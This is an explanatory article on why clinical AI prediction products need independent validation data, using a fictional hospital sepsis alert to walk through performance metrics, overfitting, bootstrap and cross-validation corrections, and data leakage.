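# Why clinical AI products built on one dataset usually need a separate dataset for independent validation

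## What validation means and the argument for separate data

A clinical AI product is software that uses patient data, such as vital signs, blood results or a scan, to produce an estimate that doctors or nurses use in care. The estimate may concern a disease the patient already has or a future event, such as a heart attack. Developers usually build such a product from one dataset of past patients with known outcomes. Validation measures how well the finished product performs for its intended purpose. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) warn in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* that a model often looks excellent in the data used to build it but much less accurate in a separate dataset, even one from the same population. Reusing the original records for validation, though convenient, can therefore make a product seem more accurate than it is.

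### One hospital's sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. In a fictional example, a company wants to sell hospitals software that warns of sepsis. One hospital supplies the records of 10,000 adults from its general wards, 8% of whom later developed sepsis. Six hours after a patient arrives on the ward, the software will use their record to estimate the risk of sepsis over the next two days.

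The company's data scientists randomly split the records into groups of 7,000, 2,000 and 1,000. They train the model on the 7,000 records, using an algorithm that adjusts the model's weights until the predicted risks fit the known outcomes as closely as possible. The weights are the internal numbers that turn inputs into a risk. The data scientists tune the model by training thirty versions with different settings, comparing them on the 2,000 records, and keeping the best one.

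The surviving model outputs a risk between 0% and 100%, but a nurse needs to know whether to go and look at the patient. So the team returns to the 2,000 tuning patients and finds that a threshold of 15% would set off an alert for about one patient in five, which the wards think they can handle. The team sets the threshold at 15% and only then tests the alert on the last 1,000 patients.

By that point, 9,000 of the 10,000 patients have shaped the product. The team fitted the weights to 7,000 patients and used the 2,000 tuning patients only to choose the final version and set the threshold, but both groups are development data, which leaves the last 1,000 patients as test data.

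The product also includes more than the model. Its code pulls heart rate, temperature and lactate (a blood marker of poor circulation) from the record, converts units and fills in missing values. It also has an alert threshold, a message on the nurse's screen, and a statement that the alert is intended for adults on general wards, as a prompt to reassess the patient and not as a diagnosis. Changing any of these can change performance even if the model's weights stay the same. For example, some laboratories report lactate in milligrams per decilitre and others in millimoles per litre, and the same result is about nine times larger in the first unit. An alert that mixes up the two units will fail even if the model is good.

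The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, makes the same distinction in its 2025 draft guidance for manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It uses "model" only for the mathematical construct that generates a prediction from new input, and "AI-enabled device" for the whole product. The FDA asks manufacturers how they process inputs and chose any thresholds, who will use the output and where in the clinical workflow, and how the tested version differs from the released one, if at all. A meaningful test therefore needs a locked model, one whose weights, input processing and thresholds are fixed before the test.

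### Two meanings of "validation"

The word "validation" has two established meanings, and in the sepsis example they attach to different groups of patients.

In machine learning, "validation" is part of building a model. *Data mining in clinical big data*, a guide to methods for medical researchers, repeats the statistician Brian Ripley's definitions, in which developers use a training set to fit the model's weights, a validation set to tune its design, and a test set only to assess the fully specified model.

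In device regulation, validation means nearly the opposite. The FDA draft takes its definition from the US quality rules for devices, which define validation as confirmation, by objective evidence, that a device can consistently meet the requirements for a specific intended use. By this definition, only the 1,000 could count. The AI community uses the word for training and tuning, so the FDA asks manufacturers not to use it that way in their submissions.

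The guidance is still a draft, and the FDA has made finishing it a priority for fiscal year 2027, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The definition of validation that the draft quotes has since been removed from the regulation. The current *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the rules, takes its definitions from two international standards, ISO 13485 and ISO 9000. The ISO 9000 definition, which the online technical dictionary Electropedia reproduces in its entry *validation* (2024), drops "consistently" but still requires objective evidence and ties validation to a specific intended use. That tie matters most, because it means the sepsis alert can pass or fail only for a specific use, such as adults on general wards with nurses reading the messages.

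A hospital that reads "validated on 2,000 patients" in a brochure cannot tell which meaning the seller intended. Research papers also use the word inconsistently. *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 201 papers, most of them from 2018, on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) for diagnosis from medical images. In 118 papers "validation" meant tuning alone, in 74 it meant testing alone, and in nine it meant both. Medical journals were no more consistent than other journals. Of the 74 papers that used the word for testing, 20 had no held-out data to test on, so a reader who took "validated" in the regulatory sense would have been misled.

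*AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences* (2025), a tutorial published after that survey and meant to clear up the confusion, reports that people still commonly mix up testing and validation. It adds another usage, in which a "testing set" is usually a separately collected dataset and "validation data" are what researchers hold back when they have only one dataset. The reporting guideline for prediction studies, *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), calls the data used to measure performance "evaluation data" and mostly stops using the word "validation".

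"Validation" keeps its regulatory sense from here on: measuring how the finished product performs for its intended use. The 2,000 records are tuning data.

### Measuring performance on 1,000 patients

Suppose the test on the last 1,000 patients gives the results below. The rows group patients by the model's predicted risk, and the alert fires at 15% and above.

| Predicted risk | Average prediction | Patients | Developed sepsis | Did not | Observed rate | Alert |
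|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | 1% | 500 | 5 | 495 | 1% | No |
| 2% to under 15% | 5% | 300 | 15 | 285 | 5% | No |
| 15% to under 50% | 30% | 150 | 30 | 120 | 20% | Yes |
| 50% and over | 80% | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% | Yes |
| All | 10.5% | 1,000 | 80 | 920 | 8% | 200 alerts |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition for whom the alert fires. Eighty patients developed sepsis and the alert fired for 60 of them, so sensitivity is 75%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom the alert does not fire. The alert did not fire for 780 of the 920 patients without sepsis, so specificity is 85%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. Here it is 60 of 200, or 30%, so about three of every ten alerts a nurse answers will be for patients who go on to develop sepsis.

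Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. If the same alert had the same sensitivity and specificity at a hospital where 2% of patients develop sepsis, it would catch 15 of the 20 cases among 1,000 patients and raise about 149 false alarms. Its positive predictive value would be 9%.

All three numbers also change with the threshold. If the company raised it to 50% without changing the model, sensitivity would fall to 38%, while specificity would rise to 98% and positive predictive value to 60%.

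The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on any threshold. Medical statisticians often call it the c statistic. It is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, with a tie counting as half. The table contains 80 × 920 = 73,600 such pairs. If everyone in a row had the same score, the patient with sepsis would have the higher score in 63,300 of them, counting ties as halves, and the AUC would be 0.86. Random ranking would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. This ability to rank is called discrimination, and Collins and colleagues note that how much of it is enough depends on the context.

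Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and how often the outcome occurred. For patients with a predicted risk under 15%, the two agreed exactly. Above that, the model overstated the risk. Of the patients given a 30% risk, 20% developed sepsis, and of those given an 80% risk, 60% did. Across all patients, the model predicted 105 cases and 80 occurred.

A model can have a good AUC but bad calibration. Halving every predicted risk leaves the ranking unchanged, so the AUC stays at 0.86, but the 15% threshold now catches only patients whose predicted risk was at least 30% before. Collins and colleagues expect models that perform poorly on new patients to have problems with calibration more often than with discrimination. Typically, the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. This pattern points to overfitting, meaning the model has fitted quirks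 of its development data that do not recur elsewhere.

### The kinds of test

The company could have filled that table with other patients. The options can be roughly ranked by how much the test patients differ from those used to develop the product. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, a review of the methods literature, explains that the greater the difference, the stronger the test of whether performance carries over.

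On the bottom rung the company scores the alert on the same data that built it. Statisticians call the result apparent performance.

The company used the next method, a random split. Researchers often describe the held-out part as independent because no patient appears in both parts. Collins and colleagues call that label a misnomer, because both parts come from the same dataset and source. *Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3* (2013), a paper on standards for research into patients' future outcomes, similarly objects that the two parts differ in time and place only by chance. It found random splits in 14 of 61 studies that developed a model. Resampling methods such as cross-validation and bootstrapping make better use of the records by drawing the development and test groups many times, but they too estimate performance for patients from that one source. Random splits and resampling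 together make up internal validation.

For a temporal validation, the company would wait and test the product on the following year's admissions at the same hospital. Some staff will have changed, and perhaps a laboratory machine, but the building and the record system will be the same. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, count this as external validation, but Collins and colleagues count it as internal when developers merely split an existing dataset by date. It seems safest to call it temporal validation, rather than internal or external, and ask what changed between the two periods.

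External validation uses data from a source that played no part in development, which for the sepsis alert means another hospital. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* (2026), a review of AI for diabetes, distinguishes a change of site from a change of population. A model for reading retinal photographs may do well with a second hospital's camera, but if that hospital sees similar patients in the same years, the result doesn't show how the model performs on other patients or in a later period. By the same reasoning, testing the sepsis alert at a hospital across town is a weaker test than testing it at a rural hospital abroad. Testing an alert developed for adults on children would be a larger change still, which the methods literature calls domain validation.

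In a prospective validation, the company locks the product and writes down how it will analyse the results before it enrols patients or collects data. Unlike in the other tests, the test data do not exist when the company makes its last decision about the product, so nobody can have looked at them. This is true whether the validation takes place at the original hospital or at new ones.

Published studies often report little or no independent validation. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026) reviewed 169 studies of AI for chronic kidney disease. In 136 of them, the reviewers could not identify any independent holdout or external validation. Twelve used a held-out split from the same cohort, 17 tested at another institution or in another region, and four used an independent external cohort or dataset. None separately tested their models on patients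 from a later period. Some of the 136 may have done more validation than they reported, but readers cannot tell which.

### The argument in four premises

The case for a separate dataset runs as follows.

1. Performance measured on data that shaped the product is inflated.
2. Holding out part of the data cures this only if that part stayed isolated from every decision about the product.
3. Even a part that stayed isolated shares the peculiarities of its source: the hospital's patients, equipment, habits of testing and ways of recording.
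4. The product will serve other patients, in other places or at other times.

Therefore the developer usually needs a separate dataset to learn how well the product will work.

Premises 1 and 2 alone show only that validation needs separate patients, which a carefully held-out share of one hospital's records can provide. The need for a separate source depends on premises 3 and 4, and a critic who accepts the need for a clean split can still reject a separate source by denying either premise.

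The premises also need different kinds of support. Premise 1 is statistical. It applies whenever someone fits a flexible model to a finite sample, whatever the disease, although the size of the inflation varies with the sample and the model. Premise 2 is partly statistical and partly historical. Statistical theory supports the claim that untouched patients give a fair estimate for others from the same source, but whether the sepsis team really left its 1,000 patients untouched depends on what the team did. Premises 3 and 4 are empirical. The effect of one hospital's peculiarities on an alert's accuracy has to be measured, and premise 4 depends on where the company sells its product and how long customers keep it.

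The conclusion says "usually" because the premises hold more strongly in some cases than in others. With a very large sample and a simple model, the inflation in premise 1 can shrink to almost nothing. If a hospital builds an alert solely for its own wards, the "other places" in premise 4 don't apply, but the "other times" still do, because every patient it treats with the alert will arrive after the records used to build it. Collins and colleagues say that a model may not need immediate external validation if its development data were large and representative of the target population and the internal validation was sound. They call some journals' refusal to publish a new model without an external test outdated and misinformed. They still conclude that most models need evaluation in new data, because development data often fail to reflect the people on whom doctors will use the model. The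 FDA's draft similarly says that test data should generally come from different sites than the development data.

This conclusion also does not mean that one separate dataset is enough. Van Calster and colleagues argue that good performance at a new site does not show that a model will work everywhere, and that researchers should measure performance at many sites and keep measuring it over time. If the sepsis alert does well at a second hospital, the company still has results from only two hospitals.

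## Why performance on the development data is too high, and what resampling can correct

The sepsis team could have trained its model on all 10,000 patients and scored it on the same patients, instead of splitting them. That score would be too high (Premise 1). The excess depends on the sample and the model, and a developer can usually estimate it and subtract it without collecting data from new patients.

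### Overfitting

Whether a patient develops sepsis depends partly on factors in the record, such as lactate, and partly on factors missing from it, such as how carefully someone changed a catheter. The effects of the missing factors are noise to the model. A training algorithm cannot distinguish this noise from signal, because fitting either one lowers the training error. If the only three patients in the training data with low sodium and a broken wrist all happened to develop sepsis, a flexible enough model will assign a high risk to that combination. This improves its score on the training records but makes its prediction for the next such patient worse.

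Fitting coincidences like this is called overfitting. A model with more weights can fit more of them, but a larger sample contains fewer, because thirty patients with low sodium and a broken wrist will rarely all develop sepsis by chance.

### How large the optimism is

Optimism is the gap between performance on the development data and performance on new patients from the same population. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017) set out the exact formula for optimism under squared error, and its limits, in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*.

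Write yᵢ for the outcome of patient i and ŷᵢ for the value the model fits to that patient, with n patients in all. The training error is the average of (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)². Now imagine that the same patients, with the same inputs, went through the same days again with fresh noise, and that patient i had a new outcome yᵢ*. The expected error on the new outcomes exceeds the expected training error by

optimism = (2/n) × Σ Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)

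Expanding both squares shows why. The ŷᵢ² terms are identical, so they cancel. The yᵢ² and yᵢ*² terms have the same expectation, so they cancel too. That leaves 2E[ŷᵢyᵢ] − 2E[ŷᵢyᵢ*] for each patient. Training did not use yᵢ*, so yᵢ* is independent of ŷᵢ, and the difference equals twice the covariance of ŷᵢ and yᵢ.

The covariance measures how strongly a patient's outcome in the training data affects the model's prediction for that patient. A model that memorizes every training outcome and returns it as the prediction has zero training error. The covariance between each prediction and its outcome then equals the noise variance σ², and the optimism is 2σ². A model that assigns everyone a risk of 8%, regardless of the training data, has zero optimism but isn't useful. The derivation doesn't require a linear model or a continuous outcome, so the formula also applies to predicted risks scored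 by squared error against outcomes coded 0 and 1, but not to the AUC.

In ordinary linear regression, each patient's fitted value is a weighted sum of all the outcomes. The weight on the patient's own outcome is called the leverage, hᵢ, and the covariance is σ²hᵢ. The leverages add up to p, the number of coefficients in the model, so the optimism is 2pσ²/n.

With 200 patients, 20 weights and a noise variance of 1, the optimism is 2 × 20 × 1 / 200 = 0.2. If the linear model has the right form, the expected training error is 0.9 and the expected error on new outcomes is 1.1. A model with the true weights would have an expected error of 1, so the fitted model looks better on its training data than the best possible model.

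Real patients do not come back with identical inputs. Rosset and Tibshirani also work out the case of new patients whose inputs are new draws from a normal distribution, where the optimism is (pσ²/n) × (2 + (p+1)/(n−p−1)). With 20 weights this barely matters, because the expected error goes from 1.10 to 1.11. With more weights it matters a lot:

| Weights (p), with 200 patients | Training error | Error on new outcomes, same inputs | Error on new patients |
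|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.01 |
| 150 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 4.06 |

The training error falls with each row of the table, while the error on new patients rises. With 20 weights and 20,000 patients, all three errors would be within about 0.001 of 1.

The number of weights is a poor guide to optimism in more elaborate models, though. The lasso is a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero. When noise is normally distributed, its optimism depends on the expected number of nonzero weights rather than the number of candidate inputs. Neural networks have millions of weights and various constraints on those weights. No formula gives the optimism of such models, so developers have to measure it.

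### The same effect in trauma patients

Collins and colleagues measured it with records from CRASH-2, a trial of a drug against bleeding in 20,207 trauma patients, of whom 3,089 died within 28 days. They predicted death in hospital from 14 predictors using logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. Four predictors were clinical (age, sex, systolic blood pressure and a coma score), and the other ten were noise, unrelated to death. They drew 500 random subsets at each of several sizes from 200 to 10,000 patients, fitted a model to each subset, and computed its AUC on the same subset.

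A model fitted to all 20,207 patients had an AUC of 0.815. In small subsets, the apparent AUC was much higher on average, and individual values ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. A subset of 200 patients contains about 31 deaths, or roughly two per predictor, so ten useless predictors can easily look useful by chance. As the subsets grew, the apparent AUC varied less and its average fell towards 0.815, with a negligible difference in the largest subsets.

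Some of the small-sample values fell below 0.815, so optimism is only an average tendency, and an unlucky team can report a figure that is too low. The comparison with 0.815 probably understates the optimism. A model with ten noise predictors, fitted to 200 patients, will do worse on new patients than one fitted to 20,207, so its apparent AUC is further above its own true AUC than above 0.815.

### Bootstrap correction

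A team with only 500 records can't repeat this exercise, because it has no population of 20,207 to draw from. The bootstrap uses the team's own dataset as a stand-in for the population. Collins and colleagues give the steps:

1. Build the model on all the records and compute its apparent performance.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of the same size from the records, with replacement, so that some patients appear twice or more and others not at all.
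3. Build a new model on the bootstrap sample, repeating every step of the original model-building.
4. Score this new model twice, on the bootstrap sample and on the original records. The difference is one estimate of the optimism.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and average the differences.
6. Subtract the average from the apparent performance in step 1.

Suppose the 500-record model has an apparent AUC of 0.88. The bootstrap models average 0.90 on their own samples and 0.85 on the original records, so the estimated optimism is 0.05 and the corrected AUC is 0.83. The team discards the bootstrap models and keeps the original model. Earlier work suggested that 200 repetitions are enough to estimate the optimism precisely, but Collins and colleagues recommend at least 500 now that the extra repetitions take little computing time. The same procedure corrects the calibration slope, which falls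 below 1 when predictions are too extreme. The team can multiply the model's weights by the corrected slope to make the predictions less extreme.

The corrected figure estimates how well models built this way, from this many patients, perform on new patients from the population that the dataset represents. For logistic regression, Steyerberg, Harrell and colleagues (2001) found in *Internal validation of predictive models* that bootstrapping gave stable estimates with little bias.

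Bootstrap correction can fail badly for a model that nearly memorises its training data. About 63% of the original patients also appear in any given bootstrap sample, so the second score in step 4 is measured largely on patients used to train the model. Suppose half the patients in a dataset have the disease, the inputs are pure noise, and the model copies the outcome of the most similar training patient. Its apparent error is zero and its true error is 50%. On the original records, each bootstrap model makes no errors on the 63% of patients in its sample and is wrong half the time on the other 37%, for an overall error of about 18%. The corrected error is therefore also about 18%, far below the true error.

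*Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) describes the usual correction. The developer scores each patient using only models trained on bootstrap samples that left that patient out. In the copying example, this gives the correct error rate of 50%. For models that overfit less, the estimated error is too high, because each bootstrap model has trained on only about 63% of the distinct patients. The .632 estimator therefore adds 0.632 times the left-out error to 0.368 times the apparent error. In the example this gives 32%, which is still too low. A later version, .632+, gives the left-out error more weight as overfitting gets worse. In the example that weight reaches 1, so the estimate is 50%.

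### Cross-validation

Cross-validation avoids the overlap. In k-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the records into k equal groups, usually five or ten, builds a model on all but one of them, scores it on the group left out, and repeats this until every group has been left out once. The average of the k scores is the performance estimate. The sepsis team could divide its 10,000 records into ten groups of 1,000 and build ten temporary models, each on 9,000 records. It would then build an eleventh model on all 10,000 records and sell that one.

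Cross-validation with as many groups as patients is called leave-one-out cross-validation. In linear regression it needs no refitting, because the error for a left-out patient equals that patient's training error divided by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the patient's leverage. In the example with 200 patients and 20 weights, the average leverage is 0.1. If every patient had that leverage, the expected squared error would rise from 0.9 to 0.9/0.81, or 1.11, the figure in the table for new patients. Leave-one-out estimates have almost no bias but can vary a lot between datasets, which is why Ambroise and McLachlan preferred ten groups for their data.

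Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) prove in *Cross-validation* that, in ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models that the same method would produce from other training sets drawn from the same population. It does not estimate the error of the specific model about to be used, though most users probably assume it does. Under the standard assumptions, including normally distributed noise, the estimate is independent of that model's true error once the inputs are fixed. This is because the estimate depends only on the residuals and the true error depends only on the fitted weights, which a classical result shows are independent. So if the team's 10,000 patients happened to produce an unusually bad set of weights, the cross-validation estimate would not reflect it. Bates and colleagues show that the bootstrap has the same limitation.

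They also found that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow. In a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features, four of which mattered, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. The usual calculation treats the errors as independent, but they are correlated because every observation is used for both training and testing.

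### Choosing inputs inside every fold

Bootstrap and cross-validation both require redoing every step that used the outcomes within each repetition, a requirement that is easy to break. Some of the clearest evidence comes from cancer research in the early 2000s, when researchers began to classify tumours with microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample. A typical study measured several thousand genes in 10 to 100 samples, so researchers first picked a few promising genes and then fitted a rule to those.

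Ambroise and McLachlan re-examined two well-known datasets. One had 62 colon samples (40 tumours and 22 normal) with 2,000 genes, and the other had 72 samples from two kinds of leukaemia with 7,129 genes. Published work had reported accuracy of at least 90% for rules that used two or three genes. When Ambroise and McLachlan picked the genes using all the samples and cross-validated only the later steps, a three-gene rule had an error of 6.5% on the colon data and zero on the leukaemia data. When they picked the genes again within each fold, the errors rose to about 15% and 5%.

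They then shuffled the labels of the colon samples 20 times, so that no gene could have any real connection with the labels. When they picked 128 genes before cross-validation, the cross-validated error was still close to zero. When they selected genes inside the folds, it was between 40% and 45%, roughly what guessing achieves when 40 of 62 samples are tumours.

Simon, Radmacher and colleagues (2003), in *Pitfalls in the Use of DNA Microarray Data*, addressed the same problem, and Simon (2003), in *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data*, gives the results of their simulation. They generated 20 random profiles of 6,000 genes each, called ten of them class 1 and ten class 2, and built a classifier. An honest estimate should be about ten errors out of 20. They repeated this on many simulated datasets:

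| How they estimated the error | Result |
|---|---|
| Scoring on the training samples | No errors in 98.2% of datasets |
| Cross-validation after choosing genes on all samples | No errors in 90.2% of datasets |
| Cross-validation with genes chosen again in each fold | Median of 11 errors out of 20 |

The middle row shows that cross-validation helps little when the genes have already been chosen using all the samples. If a researcher keeps genes that differ between the classes at a significance level of 0.1%, about six of 6,000 noise genes will pass by chance. Those genes happen to correlate with the labels of these 20 samples, including the one that cross-validation later leaves out, and leaving it out doesn't undo its influence on the choice. In the bottom row, where the method is correct, the number of errors still ranged from 0 to 20, so with 20 samples even a correct method can give almost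 any error rate.

The same mistake has occurred in real studies, including one Simon describes that predicted whether breast cancer would spread within five years. Among the 44 patients whose cancer did not spread, the error rate was 27% by the faulty estimate and 41% by the proper one. The researchers had calculated both, but they published the proper figure only in supplementary material on a website.

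Repeating the selection in each fold usually produces a different list of genes each time, often sharing only a few with the original. Cross-validation tests the procedure for choosing genes and fitting weights rather than any particular list, so this variation is expected and is not a defect in the method.

The sepsis team could make the same error with hospital records. Suppose the records held 900 laboratory values and vital signs, and the team used all 10,000 patients to choose the 40 most strongly related to sepsis before splitting the data. Every later fold or split would be slightly contaminated, because the patients held out for testing had helped determine the choice. The bias would be far smaller than in the gene studies, because the team would be choosing among 900 inputs with 800 sepsis cases, rather than among 6,000 with 20 samples. But the team would have to redo the selection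 inside each fold to find out how small.

### Nested cross-validation

Tuning is another choice that uses the outcomes. The sepsis team never trained on the tuning patients, but the best score among its thirty versions is still too high, because picking the highest score favors versions that did well on those patients partly by chance.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, give a simple argument that the lowest of several error estimates tends to be too low. Suppose k settings all have the same true error, and each estimate is equally likely to fall above or below it. If the estimates are independent, the chance that the lowest one falls below the true error is 1 − (1/2)^k, which is 75% with two settings and almost 100% with thirty. In practice the estimates tend to rise and fall together because they come from the same training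 and tuning patients, so the bias is smaller than it would be if they were independent.

They measured the bias with simulated datasets of 40 samples and 6,000 genes, again with no real difference between the classes. They tuned a classifier by choosing the setting with the lowest cross-validated error, then reported that error. It averaged 37.8% for one type of classifier and 41.7% for another, although the true error was 50%. This bias is much smaller than the bias from choosing genes in advance, but it could still make a worthless test look mildly promising.

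Varma and Simon's solution is to put one cross-validation inside another. For each outer fold, the developer sets some patients aside and runs the whole tuning procedure, with its own inner cross-validation, on the rest. The developer then builds a model with the selected setting and scores it on the patients set aside, but never uses these outer scores to make a choice. In the simulation with no real signal, the nested error estimate averaged 54.2%. In another, where ten of the 6,000 genes differed between the classes, it averaged 35.3% against a true error of 32.0%. Both estimates are slightly pessimistic, which Varma and Simon attribute to training on 39 samples instead of 40.

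Nested cross-validation estimates the performance of the whole procedure, tuning included. Each outer fold may settle on a different setting, so the result isn't a score for any one of them. (Bates and colleagues use the same name for a different method, which they designed to get the confidence intervals right.)

Nested cross-validation can take a lot of computing time. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the number of model fits as the number of outer folds × (inner folds × settings + 1). With ten outer folds, five inner folds and thirty settings, the sepsis team would need 10 × (5 × 30 + 1) = 1,510 fits. That would take about 25 minutes for a logistic regression that fits in a second, but more than four years of computing for a neural network that takes a day to train.

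### The dispute over random splitting

That difference probably helps explain why machine-learning teams routinely split their data at random, once, and test on the held-out part, while many medical statisticians want them to stop. In *Validation in prediction research*, Steyerberg calls on researchers to abandon random splitting when they validate prediction models.

The statisticians' first complaint is that splitting wastes data, because the model does not learn from the patients held out for testing. Collins and colleagues tested this on subsets of the CRASH-2 data, using 70% of each subset for development and 30% for testing. A subset of 200 patients gave 140 for development and 60 for testing, with only about nine deaths among the 60. The models were worse because they were developed on fewer patients, and the test AUCs were low and varied widely. Using every patient for development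 and correcting with the bootstrap came closest to the large-sample value. Austin and Steyerberg (2017), in *Events per variable (EPV) and the relative performance of different strategies*, likewise conclude that splitting is inefficient for regression models and prefer bootstrap correction.

The second complaint is that small test sets give very imprecise estimates of performance. Steyerberg cites a leukaemia study in which a model for predicting relapse was developed on 44 patients and tested on ten. Three of the ten relapsed, and the model separated them perfectly from the other seven. When Steyerberg simulated tests of that size, a model with a true AUC of 0.8 separated the groups perfectly 15% of the time and did worse than chance 5% of the time. With 100 events (patients who have the outcome), 95% of the estimates fell between 0.75 and 0.85, and with 500 events between 0.78 and 0.82.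 He treats 100 events as a minimum. The sepsis team's test set has 80, and a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.81 to 0.91 around its AUC of 0.86.

Early results from small samples can also shrink a lot in later studies. Steyerberg cites a 70-gene test for breast cancer whose developers built it on 78 patients and validated it on 19. They reported that high-risk patients had 18 times the risk of low-risk patients. That ratio was 5.1 in a later study of 295 women and 2.4 in a prospective trial with 6,693 women.

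The third complaint is that a random split is easy to manipulate. A team that dislikes its result can split again with a different random seed, and keep going until the test part contains patients whose outcomes are easy to predict. Readers would see only the last split. Bootstrap results can also be reported selectively, but averaging over hundreds of samples leaves much less chance variation to exploit.

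A larger sample weakens the first two complaints, but Steyerberg then objects that the split is no longer needed. With more than 100,000 events and fewer than 100 predictors, he says, the optimism in average performance is negligible, so scoring the model on its development data would give practically the same result as scoring it on a held-out set. He would rather researchers with that much data study how performance varies between hospitals or practices.

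That rule of thumb doesn't carry over to a neural network with millions of weights, and here the machine-learning side has a good case for splitting the data. Such a network can overfit 100,000 events, so it needs testing on data it wasn't trained on, and refitting it 500 times for a bootstrap is usually infeasible. Collins and colleagues accept a split when a model is too complex to refit, or when legal restrictions stop a developer from combining two datasets, provided both parts are very large.

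Another argument for splitting the data is that a held-out set can measure the exact model the company will sell, as long as the company doesn't retrain it on all the data afterwards. Resampling measures the procedure used to build the model, and that procedure often includes human judgment. If the sepsis team looked at some plots, dropped an odd-looking variable and spent a week debating how to define sepsis, software can't repeat those decisions in each of 500 bootstrap samples. A test set that stayed locked away during that work still gives a fair result. Simon, who did much to expose bad cross-validation, defends splitting on similar grounds. He praises an international lymphoma study that tried several kinds of predictor on two-thirds of its samples and opened the remaining third only after the collaborators had agreed on one fully specified model.

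Each side seems right about the kind of work it mostly does. Bootstrapping or nested cross-validation is better than a single split when a team has a few hundred or a few thousand patients and a computer can run the whole modelling process. A single split is the practical choice when the model takes a lot of computation to train or building it requires a lot of human judgement, but only if the test set contains several hundred events and the team splits the data once. Baygin and colleagues add that nested cross-validation has little benefit when a team has fully specified its model in advance and has a large, untouched test set.

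Validation is difficult when a model takes a lot of computation to train and there is little data. Resampling requires too much computation because the model must be refitted many times, and splitting the data leaves too few patients for either development or validation. Steyerberg advises accepting that small studies are exploratory and can't produce a test ready for clinical use. That seems correct, though companies with a product to sell may be reluctant to do so.

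By these standards, the sepsis team chose badly if its model took little compute to refit. Developing the model on all 800 sepsis cases and using nested cross-validation would have produced a slightly better model and a more precise estimate of its performance. If the model was a large neural network, splitting the data was reasonable, but the test set was too small.

### What remains unknown

Suppose the team repeats every step inside every fold, widens its confidence intervals, and has ten million records from the same hospital instead of 10,000. The optimism nearly disappears and the estimate becomes extremely precise, but it is still an estimate for patients like those in the records. According to Simon, the cross-validated error applies to future samples if the relationship between the measurements and the disease stays the same.

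Resampling can't check that condition, because every fold comes from the same place. If the hospital's laboratory reports lactate in millimoles per litre, it does so in all ten folds, so an error from mixing up the units will never appear. If the hospital's doctors order a lactate test mainly when they already suspect sepsis, a model can score well in every fold by picking up the order itself. If the staff systematically miss sepsis in patients with dementia, the "correct" answers are wrong in the same way for training and for testing. Baygin and colleagues make the general point that repeating a validation makes the result more stable but doesn't change the question it answers. When the records come from several hospitals, the team can at least leave out one hospital at a time and test the model on it, but this is impossible with a single hospital. Even with records from ten million patients,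 the team couldn't tell from those records whether an AUC of 0.86 would hold or drop to 0.70 at a hospital across town.

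## How held-out data loses its independence

The sepsis team's 1,000 test patients give a fair estimate for their hospital only if nothing about them influenced the product (Premise 2). A random split doesn't guarantee this, because information about the test patients can still reach the model even when their records are in a separate file. The only sign may be an unusually good score.

### The same patient on both sides

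Data leakage occurs when information that would not be available in real use passes into development from the test data, or into the inputs from the outcome. The simplest cause is splitting the data by the wrong unit. Suppose the hospital had exported 10,000 admissions instead of 10,000 patients. A random split would put some patients' first admission in the training data and their second in the test data. The model could then do well on the second admission because it had learned something peculiar to that patient, which would not help with new patients.

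Medical imaging is especially prone to this because one scan produces many images. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, measured the effect on a public collection of 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 people, each with one of three kinds of tumour. They trained four standard image-recognition networks under two versions of five-fold cross-validation. One version kept all of a person's slices in the same fold. The other assigned slices at random, with the same number of slices and mix of tumours in each fold, so 224 of the 233 people had slices in several folds.

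Random assignment raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the three tumour types, by 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points. For one network it rose from 93.9% to 98.2%, which means about 70% fewer errors. The same network also looked better calibrated, as its average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 3.2 percentage points to 0.3.

Li and Oluwadare also tested whether the networks were recognising individuals. They kept the test slices fixed and compared adding more slices from the test patients to the training data with adding slices of the same tumour type from other people. Only one of their five main tests gave a clear result after correction for multiple testing, although the exploratory estimates all favoured the test patients' own slices. Slices from one person share a brain, a scanner and the scanner's settings, and the experiment couldn't separate the effect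 of the brain from that of the scanner and its settings. A new patient's slices share none of these with the training data, so the score from the random split is too high under either explanation.

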